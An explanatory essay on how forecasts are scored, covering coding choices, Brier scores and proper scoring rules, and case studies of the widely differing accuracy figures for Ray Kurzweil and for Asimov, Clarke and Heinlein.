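# How to score expert and AI forecasts, and how far the result depends on coding choices

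## The steps from a statement to a score

Forecast scoring compares predictions with what later happened and expresses the result as a number. Weather forecasters had argued about how to do this for half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula that is still widely used. People now apply the same methods to forecasts about AI and forecasts made by AI systems. When the forecast is a number and the event is clearly defined, such as a 70% chance of rain at one weather station tomorrow, scoring takes only arithmetic. But many predictions are sentences, and before they can be scored, someone has to decide what the forecaster predicted, how sure they were, and whether the prediction came true.

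Coding choices are the scorer's decisions about what to count, how to read it and how to grade it. A codebook is a set of written rules that fixes these choices before grading starts, but many scorers work without one.

Suppose a newspaper columnist wrote in 2025, "By 2030 most offices will probably use AI assistants and employ fewer clerks." Suppose also that in 2030 everyone agrees that 70% of offices use AI assistants and that offices employ 10% fewer clerks in total than in 2025. Everyone also agrees that the cuts fell mostly on large offices, and that only 45% of offices have fewer clerks than before. The columnist's score can still range from excellent to dreadful, depending on the coding choices.

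### One sentence, five steps

The scorer first decides whether the column contains any claims, the units that each receive one score. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* gives one possible rule in its 2025 instructions to a language model that assists fact-checkers. The model should keep a sentence that contains at least one specific and verifiable proposition, even if some of its terms are ambiguous. The columnist's sentence would probably pass. A stricter scorer would require a threshold and a data source, notice that "AI assistants" is undefined and "fewer" has no starting date, and reject the sentence, leaving nothing to score.

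Written instructions reduce this disagreement but do not eliminate it. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), a study of statements that companies make when they first offer shares to the public, compared the claims that human annotators marked with those that language models extracted. One model, GPT-6 Luna, did not extract a sentence about a board's goal of developing senior leaders, though the annotators had marked it as a claim. The study counts this as an omission, but an understandable one, since a goal is not quite a prediction.

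The next step is to decide whether to split a statement into separate claims. The columnist joined two assertions with "and". A scorer can treat them as one claim, which is correct only if both halves are, or grade them as two. If the AI half came true and the clerk half did not, the columnist scores either 0 out of 1 or 1 out of 2. The IPO study has a real example of this too, in which the same model combined a company's expectation of intense competition with its expectation that advertising money would move from traditional television to internet-connected TV. The study lists the result as an error because the two forecasts need separate assessments. However, the columnist may have meant a single forecast that the assistants would replace the clerks, in which case splitting it gives credit for the easy half.

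The scorer also has to decide how to treat the word "probably". One option is to ignore it and grade the sentence as a yes-or-no forecast. There is precedent for this in a verification guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which lists yes/no and multi-category methods for worded forecasts and keeps probabilistic methods for forecasts that give probabilities. The other option is to turn the word into a number, but the columnist gave none, and 0.8 and 0.6 are both reasonable readings.

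The fourth step is resolution, which means deciding whether the predicted thing happened. On the supposed facts, the AI half of the prediction is easy to resolve, but the clerk half depends on what one counts. Taken literally, "most offices will employ fewer clerks" is about individual offices, and it is false because only 45% of them cut clerks. But the column was about jobs, so the prediction was presumably about the total number of clerks, which did fall. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, discusses this conflict between a question's wording and its intent. Its author argues in the comments that intent should decide where the wording is ambiguous but change nothing where the wording is clear. A commenter replied that what is clear to some people is not clear to others, which seems right, and the clerk prediction is a fair example.

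Scorers also differ in which verdicts they allow. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a model that reads a news article to resolve a question can answer true, false, or that the article doesn't support either answer. A claim that gets the third verdict has no outcome to score. Other scorers allow intermediate verdicts, such as "partially correct", and then need a rule for converting them to numbers.

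Last, the scorer computes something and averages it. The simplest summary is the hit rate, the share of scored claims graded as correct. It takes no account of confidence. The Brier score does: it is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For yes/no events, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* writes it as

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

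where $N$ is the number of claims, $f_t$ is the probability given to claim $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not.

Here is the columnist's sentence under the choices described so far, with the facts of 2030 the same in every row.

| Splitting, and how the scorer counts clerks | Hit rate | Brier score if "probably" means 0.8 | Brier score if "probably" means 0.6 |
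|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, total number of clerks | 1 of 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| One claim, office by office | 0 of 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Two claims, total number of clerks | 2 of 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Two claims, office by office | 1 of 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The choices interact. Reading "probably" as 0.6 instead of 0.8 worsens the columnist's score in the rows where everything came true and improves it in the other two, so which reading is more generous depends on the later steps. Splitting the statement makes no difference when both halves come true, but a large difference when one fails.

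The average score also depends on whether the scorer gives equal weight to each claim or to each sentence. Suppose the column contained a second, simple prediction, also marked "probably", which came true and scores 0.04. If the scorer splits the first sentence, counts office by office and reads "probably" as 0.8, the three claims score 0.04, 0.64 and 0.04, for an average of 0.24. Weighting each sentence equally instead means averaging the first sentence's 0.34 with the second's 0.04, which gives 0.19. The same change in weighting raises the hit rate from 67% to 75%.

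The scale of a Brier score also depends on convention. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps over every possible outcome, so "rain" and "no rain" each contribute, and the score runs from 0 to 2. The yes/no version above runs from 0 to 1 and gives half the value for the same forecasts. A reader comparing published Brier scores therefore needs to know which version each paper uses.

### What makes a score good, and good compared with what

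Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would game the scoring system. A forecaster who knows the formula may find it easier to work out which forecast scores well than to predict the weather. The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives essentially this definition, and calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

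The Brier score passes this test, and the check is short. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $f$. The expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $f = p$. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 1.0 or retreating to 0.6 raises it to 0.20. The hit rate does not penalize misreporting in this way. If the scorer counts anything above 50% as a "yes", a forecaster who believes 0.6 has the same expected hit rate after writing "certainly" as after reporting 0.6.

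(Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better for them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature uses both directions. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is another proper rule, and in that form higher is better.)

Propriety guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only when forecasters choose their own probabilities. If the scorer supplied the 0.8 for the columnist's "probably", the formula gave the columnist no reason to be honest in 2025, and the score partly reflects the scorer's reading of that word.

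Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated probability was between 0 and 0.19, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with the forecasts. When it was between 0.80 and 1.00, it rained only half the time, so the forecaster was much too sure of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and a single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

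That dull forecaster can serve as a baseline, a simple forecast to compare others against. The crudest baseline gives everything a 50% chance and scores 0.25. Compared with that, the columnist's 0.04 is very good and the 0.34 is worse than forecasting 50% every time. The past frequency is usually a harder baseline to beat. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his 0-to-2 scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, cutting the error by a little over half. Brier points out that nobody knows the exact frequency in advance, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from older records. For offices that adopt AI assistants, it is not obvious what those records would be.

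### Tournament questions and found predictions

Nearly all of this trouble arises because the forecast comes from a column. If the columnist had entered a forecasting tournament instead, someone else would have made most of the coding choices beforehand.

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, describe this kind of forecasting as three steps: define a question with clear resolution criteria, submit numerical estimates, and evaluate which estimate came closest. The best-known example is a four-year competition on geopolitical and economic questions run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers joined it in 2011 with a team of volunteers and won. Public platforms such as Metaculus now work similarly, and their questions come with a lot of supporting detail. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting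 Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tests AI forecasts using a prompt with slots for the question's title, background, resolution criteria, fine print and scheduled resolution time.

The question writer chooses what to ask, splits it into separate questions and defines what will count, all before anyone knows the answer. The forecaster enters a number, so nobody has to interpret a word like "probably". Everyone can also answer the same questions. This matters because, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise a forecaster may look good because they picked easy questions.

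*Systematizing Epistemics* compares a pundit's prediction with a prediction market question. The pundit says that there will be increased Chinese aggression this year, and gives himself a high grade whatever happens. The market question is whether a confrontation between different countries in the South China Sea will cause a death before the end of the year. Anyone can resolve the market question, but it is narrower, so a year of blockades and rammed ships without a death would resolve as "no". In the essay's example of narrowing that went wrong, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020 could turn into a question about how fast countries rolled out tests. Setting fixed criteria still takes judgement, but it is exercised before anyone can bend it towards a known result, and forecasters can read the criteria.

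The other kind, found predictions, come from books, interviews, company statements and posts, and were mostly made without scoring in mind. The scorer performs all five steps afterwards, often knowing how things turned out. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong, jessicata grades a number of found predictions about AI. One is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. jessicata marks it "False in the relevant sense" and notes that lines of code are not a relevant measure. A commenter objected that they are a fairly natural measure of how much code is written, and may well be what Amodei meant. The disagreement was as much about what he had predicted as about what happened. Writing a codebook in advance would at least have required the scorer to choose a measure.

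Some found predictions are more precise. In the same collection, Aidan McLau gives a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. By jessicata's grading, none did, so the forecast scores 0.36. Scoring it takes almost no coding choices. But few entries in the list include a number, and several are more like Roko Mijic's expectation that an intelligence explosion in the next decade will "get very messy".

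Many older forecasts are also vague. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge. For example, a 1983 forecast said that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, but it did not define "large" or "significant". A vague forecast can still be scored as true if it is true on every reasonable reading. When reasonable readings lead to different grades, the grade depends on the scorer's choice, which is why coding choices matter most for found predictions. This is also how the futurist Ray Kurzweil can have several very different accuracy figures.

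Most AI timeline predictions, which state when a given level of AI will exist, belong with the found ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe the historical ones as largely informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, from single remarks to large surveys and "of varying levels of quality". Anyone summarising these predictions has to start coding them before any outcome is known. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements, reports a median date of 2033 for when people's predictions suggest that human-level AI is still less likely than not, and 2037 for when they suggest that it is more likely than not. To derive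 these dates from remarks in ordinary prose, someone had to decide what each remark implied about when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing.

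## One forecaster, many accuracy figures: Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed an early machine for reading printed text aloud to blind people, and who has published predictions about technology since 1990. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He argues that computing and other information technologies improve exponentially, and he expects a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book's predictions as one of its five case studies. The accuracy of his earlier predictions helps in judging the one for 2029, but the main published estimates of the share of his predictions for 2009 that were correct range from 30% to 94%.

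The graders disagreed on how many predictions the book makes for 2009. Kurzweil told a critic in January 2010 that there were 108, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. By October, his count was 147 (Kurzweil, 2010, *How My Predictions Are Faring*). Stuart Armstrong, the researcher behind most of the outside grading, first counted 63 paragraphs containing predictions and later divided the text into 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports grades for those statements from nine volunteers he recruited and from a second group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points for good works.

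| Grader | Unit graded | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 (in IEEE Spectrum) | 108 predictions | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 of 63 paragraphs | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements | 30% | 57% | 13% |

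The "correct" column includes whatever Kurzweil called "essentially correct" and whatever the other graders called "weakly true".

### Kurzweil grades himself

Kurzweil produced the first figure in reply to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil said it was unfair to single out seven from 108. By his own count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 were essentially correct, 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off, and 1 was wrong, though he said that one was tongue in cheek.

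In his longer analysis in October, Kurzweil graded 115 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The list had 39 more predictions than his earlier one, and 25 more were entirely or essentially correct. If he kept his earlier grades, 64% of the added predictions were correct, which lowered his accuracy from 94% to 86% even though both tallies describe the end of 2009.

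"Essentially correct" means that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. He argues that a short delay doesn't undermine his vision of the future, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. His example is a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil would still call his vision essentially correct. The argument is a fair defence of his overall vision but a weak one of his dates, especially since he says that most inventions fail because of bad timing. Counting the 12 late predictions as wrong makes little difference to his score, which would still be 115 out of 147, or 78%.

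How the scorer interprets ordinary words makes more difference. One prediction was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marks it correct, partly because people wear iPods on their sleeves and a clothing company sells a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marks it correct that most portable computers have no keyboard, since he counts music players and cameras as computers. Another prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the phone, camera, headset, laptop and printer, says that many of these contain more than one computer, and gets close to a dozen. He expects multi-core processors to take the total past twelve soon, and marks the prediction "essentially correct". A commenter on Armstrong's results objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer.

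Some of these readings are defensible individually. "Common" doesn't mean "universal", and Kurzweil is right that his critics sometimes graded him as if it did. But he resolves nearly every ambiguous word in his own favour. One of his readings relies on a jacket with a lot of pockets, which a reader in 1999 is unlikely to have pictured.

Rennie also complains that Kurzweil's clearly true statements tend to come attached to doubtful ones. For example, his sentence about computers in clothing and jewellery begins by saying that computers will come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, which nobody would dispute.

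They also disagreed about facts. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use. In January 2010 he claimed that many if not most new semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie countered with a market survey's projection that, by 2015, such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and only 6% of the rest. In October Kurzweil narrowed his claim to image sensors and chips with tiny moving parts, and cited a similar 6% projection himself, but he still rejected the verdict of "false".

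### Ten paragraphs, three graders

Armstrong first graded ten of the 63 paragraphs on his own, choosing them at random. He graded them as written and gave no credit for near misses, except that he accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011. He rated five true or weakly true and four false or weakly false. He rated the tenth, about the economy, both weakly true and weakly false.

Ten paragraphs is a small sample, and Kurzweil could simply have been unlucky in the draw. To check this, Armstrong started by treating every accuracy rate $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then updated on his ten grades. With the economy paragraph counted as equally likely to be true or false, the updated distribution is proportional to

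$$p^5(1-p)^5 + p^6(1-p)^4.$$

The first term covers five true and five false, and the second covers six true and four false. The mean is about 0.55, and Kurzweil's own figure of 0.86 falls in the 99th percentile. Even if Armstrong changed his two most arguable grades to "true", 0.86 would still be at the 94th percentile. So an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the gap, if Armstrong's grades were right.

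Others thought this grading was far too generous. One commenter graded the same ten paragraphs and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%. The commenter explained that Armstrong would rate a paragraph "weakly true" if most of it held up, whereas the commenter required every part to be basically right. The commenter added that grading sentence by sentence would have given Kurzweil a higher score.

That explanation mostly fits the grades. Armstrong at least partly approved four paragraphs that the commenter failed. Three of them concerned voice assistants, reading devices for blind people and the economy, and the commenter objected to particular parts of each, such as the claim that voice assistants usually came with an animated personality. But the fourth said that cables were disappearing, and the two graders disagreed about how far this had to have gone for the paragraph to count as true. Armstrong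 called it weakly true because wireless technology was on the rise, while the commenter called it false because most mice, printers and displays still had wires.

A third person scored the ten paragraphs before looking at Armstrong's verdicts, arrived at 4 out of 10, and thought that was generous. Armstrong responded to the criticism by saying he had been convinced he was erring in the other direction.

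### The volunteers and their instructions

Armstrong thought a single grader was unreliable, so he asked for volunteers. Eighteen people offered, and nine of them submitted grades. They marked each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A companion post, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, gives their instructions, which amount to a short codebook.

The volunteers had to judge the predictions against conditions in the United States up to 2011. Armstrong allowed the extra two years because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format. A statement counted as a prediction only if somebody in 1999 could have understood it and used it to their advantage. When it contained a word like "many" or "routinely", the volunteer had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have taken it to mean, and could not give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt.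 To warn against hindsight, Armstrong gives the example of the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall". Before September 11, 2001 it could have meant almost anything, including a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*, but afterwards its meaning seems obvious.

Two more rules helped Kurzweil. Volunteers were not to mark a statement down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would be a true prediction. They also had to grade each statement independently of the others. In Armstrong's ten-paragraph test, a paragraph about intelligent roads had counted as simply false. In the list of 172 it was split into two statements, one that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and one that local roads are still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, and wondered in the comments why they were separate.

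The nine volunteers produced 531 grades, about three per statement. One of them graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the grades, but Armstrong found that averaging by volunteer instead of by grade made very little difference. The result was 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Dropping the "cannot decide" grades instead of counting them against Kurzweil raises the 42% to 48%.

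The Youtopia group was harsher, rating 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. According to Armstrong, this group was not given the rule about ignoring neighbouring statements, and its members chose which statements to grade instead of following a random order. Their choices can't have mattered much, since together they graded every statement but one. The missing rule might have mattered, because someone who has just marked the prediction about intelligent roads false may be less willing to mark the one about ordinary roads true. Since both the graders and the rules were different, there is no way to say how much each contributed to the 12-point difference.

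### The predictions about 2019, and how to add up votes

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, this time with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who returned 3,078 grades. The technology news site Slashdot reported the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

Twenty-year predictions are probably harder than ten-year ones, as the drop from 42% to 24% suggests, but Armstrong had also changed the rules. He removed the grace period, so a statement had to be true in 2019 itself. A commenter pointed out that two of the statements, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Allowing another two years would have counted them as correct and raised Kurzweil's score by up to two percentage points, for a reason unrelated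 to his theory. Armstrong also replaced the ban on giving the benefit of the doubt with an instruction to use intuition where the wording was ambiguous, which may have helped Kurzweil.

The blogger Dan Luu calls the 12% "a nonsensical number" because Armstrong pooled all the raters' grades and counted the share that were "true", even though raters could skip statements. Luu prefers to average the grades for each statement first. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the three best statements average 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45, and the fourth averages 1.6. Only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true", which gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 3%.

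Skipped statements can't explain much here, although they can distort a pooled result. Of the 34 raters, 24 graded every statement, and they supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 grades. If the other ten had called 24% of their statements true, twice the pooled rate, those 24 would still have called about 9% true, three times Luu's figure. Armstrong also gave the raters the statements in random order, and found that leaving out the four who had skipped around changed nothing to two significant figures.

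Luu's point is stronger for 2009, because three grades per statement are too few to judge any one statement with much confidence. He says those volunteers picked statements arbitrarily, but Armstrong reports only three departures from the random order. The gaps made the 2009 result noisier but didn't obviously favour either side.

When the grades are complete, the pooled share is also easy to interpret. If $R$ raters each grade $N$ statements, it is

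$$\frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{s=1}^{N} v_{rs} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r,$$

where $v_{rs}$ is 1 if rater $r$ calls statement $s$ true and 0 otherwise, and $h_r$ is the hit rate that rater $r$ would have published after grading the book alone. So the pooled 12% is roughly the accuracy that a typical volunteer would have given Kurzweil, counting only "true". Luu is right that it doesn't mean that 12% of the statements are true. No particular set of statements corresponds to it.

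Luu's own method sets a very high bar for calling a statement true, because it averages the raters' scores. If 26 of 30 people call a statement true and 4 call it false, the average is $(26 \times 1 + 4 \times 5)/30 = 1.53$, which rounds to "weakly true" even though 87% said "true". A majority vote or a median would have called it true, and Luu accepts that one could argue for either. Averaging also reduces the number of statements that count as false. The raters said "false" 52% of the time, but only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) have an average of 4.5 or more. Apart from these and the 3% that count as true, 70 statements are neither true nor false by this method, and anyone who quotes the 3% should quote that number too.

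Luu also argues that a prediction read as written is either true or it isn't, so "weakly true" should count as a miss. This separate choice cuts the score from 24% to 12% without any averaging.

Averaging matters so much because the raters often disagreed. Armstrong published the mean and standard deviation of the grades for each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if the raters are spread evenly over the five grades, and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". It averaged 0.97 across all the statements, or about one step on the scale. The most disputed statement was that computing is everywhere, so it is rarely an issue if a student doesn't have a computer. Its standard deviation was 1.7 because the raters clustered at opposite ends of the scale. The next, at 1.6, was that electronic devices had fully replaced rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong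 considers this statement simply false, but suspects that the word "fully" caused disagreement.

All the raters judged five statements false, including the predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. No statement got a unanimous rating of true. The closest, with a mean of 1.3, was the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. This is why averaging removes three-quarters of the "true" share but less than half of the "false" share.

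Luu also did his own grading and gave Kurzweil 7%, but for a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had quoted the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu found the list as it stood at the time and graded it strictly. He counted 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some arguable cases included. The list begins with a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, so it isn't the one Kurzweil graded. Luu's result is a good reason not to apply the 86% figure to the Wikipedia list, but it can't be compared directly with the 86% for the 1999 book.

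Luu and Kurzweil both graded predictions about telephones that translate speech. Luu says the technology was basically hopeless in 2010. Kurzweil points to a Spanish–English phone app from October 2009 and says such apps were already popular. They could both be right, since an app can be popular even if it translates badly.

### Which choice moved which figure

The comparisons are cleanest where the graders used the same statements.

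| Figures | Same statements? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 94% and 86% | No | How many predictions he counted |
| Kurzweil's 86% and 78% | Yes | Whether late arrivals count |
| Armstrong's 50% and the commenter's 10–20% | Yes | Mostly whether every part must be right, plus how common "common" is |
| The nine volunteers' 42% and Youtopia's 30% | Yes, all but one | The raters and their instructions, together |
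| 42% for 2009 and 24% for 2019 | No | The statements, the time horizon, the raters and the rules |
| 24% and 12% for 2019 | Yes | Whether "weakly true" counts |
| 12% and 3% for 2019 | Yes | Pooling the votes or averaging by statement |
| Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% | No | The list, the grader and the strictness |

The table leaves out the gap that people argue about most: Kurzweil gave himself 86%, while Armstrong's volunteers gave him 42% for the same book and the same year. Predictions that came true late explain little of this gap, because both sides allowed a year or two of leeway. The different lists of predictions could explain more. Suppose Armstrong's 172 statements are Kurzweil's 147 predictions split into smaller parts, and that all 25 extra statements are false. Kurzweil's own grades would then give 127 out of 172, or 74%. On that assumption, at least 32 of the 44 percentage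 points come from how the two sides interpreted the statements and what they believed about the world in 2009.

The assumption may be wrong, because Armstrong could have included sentences that Kurzweil didn't regard as predictions. Rennie had the same worry about the list of 108, because he couldn't see how the intelligent highways fitted into a tally with only one prediction marked as simply wrong. Comparing the two lists sentence by sentence would show whether they differ. To examine the remaining disagreement over grades, a commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons for each grade and seeing how many they changed. Volunteers who hadn't known about the apps and wearable gadgets should move their grades towards his, while those who knew but didn't think an iPod on a sleeve was jewellery should keep theirs.

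## Choosing which statements to score

Kurzweil's graders disagreed about how many predictions his book makes, even though most of them were reading the same book. Other forecasters spread their predictions across decades of articles, interviews and posts, so the scorer also has to find the claims before grading them. The denominator of the hit rate includes only the claims the scorer keeps, so a claim the scorer misses or throws out doesn't affect the score, however wrong it was.

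Suppose a futurist makes 500 predictions and 20 come true. Dan Luu, the blogger who gave Kurzweil 7%, uses this example to explain how a poor forecaster can become famous as a good one. The hit rate is 4%, but hardly anyone checks the whole list, so the futurist can quote the 20 hits and leave out the 480 misses. Remembered quotations can also hurt a forecaster, because people enjoy repeating an embarrassing miss, so a score based on them mostly reflects what people chose to repeat.

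### Arb's study of three science fiction writers

The alternative is to collect as much of a forecaster's writing as possible and score every prediction in it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to do this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he was answering a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted to know how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, without selecting those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky vaguely remembered that people call these writers the "Big Three" of science fiction, and says he didn't shop around for others. Some selection probably remains, because readers may lose interest in writers whose imagined futures have aged badly.

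Arb left out fiction and gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It extracted predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, then dropped those that had no bearing on technology. Most of the remaining predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave the undated ones the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The date assigned to a prediction can also change how many predictions are scored. Arb at first treated an Asimov prediction of permanent cities in space as due by 2000, because most of the book was about that year. When a reader queried this, Arb found that the passage mentioned no date before 3000 and moved the prediction to its list of unresolved ones.

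Arb graded each resolved prediction as "unambiguously right", "ambiguous or near miss" or "unambiguously wrong". It also rated difficulty on a five-point scale: already known (1), agreed on by experts (2), speculative but on trend (3), above trend or oddly detailed (4), and prescient, with no trend to go on (5). *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) summarises the writers' results as not great but not terrible.

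Karnofsky published the counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He left the "ambiguous or near miss" group out of his hit rates, and the last column below shows the rates with that group counted as misses. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous dropped | Hit rate, ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
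| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

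The two hit rates have a simple relationship. If $R$ predictions are right, $W$ are wrong and $A$ are ambiguous, then

$$\frac{R}{R+W+A} = \frac{R}{R+W}\left(1-\frac{A}{R+W+A}\right).$$

Counting ambiguous claims as misses therefore lowers the hit rate in proportion to their share of the claims. That share is 10% for Heinlein and 21% for Asimov, but 35% for Asimov's technology predictions, so his hit rate for those, which was his best, falls the most, from 73% to 48%.

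The choice of subject affects Asimov's score even more. Besides predictions about pure technology, Arb included predictions about how technology would interact with the economy and culture. By subtraction, Asimov got 12 of these right and 25 wrong, a hit rate of 32%, compared with 73% for technology. Karnofsky considers the technology predictions the most relevant to forecasts about AI, but the 32% may be more relevant for a reader interested in how AI will affect jobs.

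A pooled rate for the three writers would mostly reflect Clarke, who made 325 of the 458 predictions. The pooled rate is 44% with the ambiguous predictions dropped, while the average of the three writers' rates is 41%.

The difficulty ratings are supposed to show whether the hits were easy, but oddly, Asimov and Clarke did better on the predictions rated difficult. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and 42% of the others, while Clarke got 58% and 45%. Only Heinlein did worse on the difficult ones. Asimov and Clarke may have been better at bold predictions, or the raters may have known which predictions came true when they judged difficulty. It is easier to call a prediction "prescient" if it came true. Rating difficulty before looking up the outcomes would help, although a rater in 2022 would already know some of them.

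The strictest figures are also unstable because they are based on few predictions. Karnofsky's narrowest category contains difficult technology predictions with a definite date. Asimov's 83% there comes from five right and one wrong, with another four ambiguous, and Clarke's 55% comes from six right and five wrong. Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would be able to contact their friends anywhere on Earth was in this category when Karnofsky drafted his post, but Arb later lowered its difficulty to 3, a change Karnofsky disagrees with. Putting it back would raise Clarke's rate to 58%.

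### Questions, "may well" and trends that continue

Luu reviewed the Arb study later in 2022 and found entries graded "unambiguously right" that he would not have scored at all. One is a series of questions about computers and professional sport, including whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. Luu points out that the passage wouldn't be false even if none of this happened. He is clearly right about this entry, and including it could only help the forecaster.

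Another entry says that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu drops statements like this because they are true whether or not the event happens. But "may well" usually means more than "it is possible that", so a scorer willing to assign it a probability could keep the claim. If the scorer can only mark claims right or wrong, dropping this one is better than counting it as right.

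Luu also doesn't score predictions that a current trend will become somewhat bigger or more important, such as a prediction that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. This rule is harder to defend, because trends sometimes stop, so excluding these predictions removes misses as well as easy hits. Luu himself says that the futurist Alvin Toffler had "an incredible knack" for naming a trend as important just when it was about to end. Luu also applies the rule inconsistently. He gives Kurzweil credit for predicting wide use of cochlear implants, even though he describes this as the continuation of slow, steady growth. Keeping these claims and marking them as easy would preserve more information.

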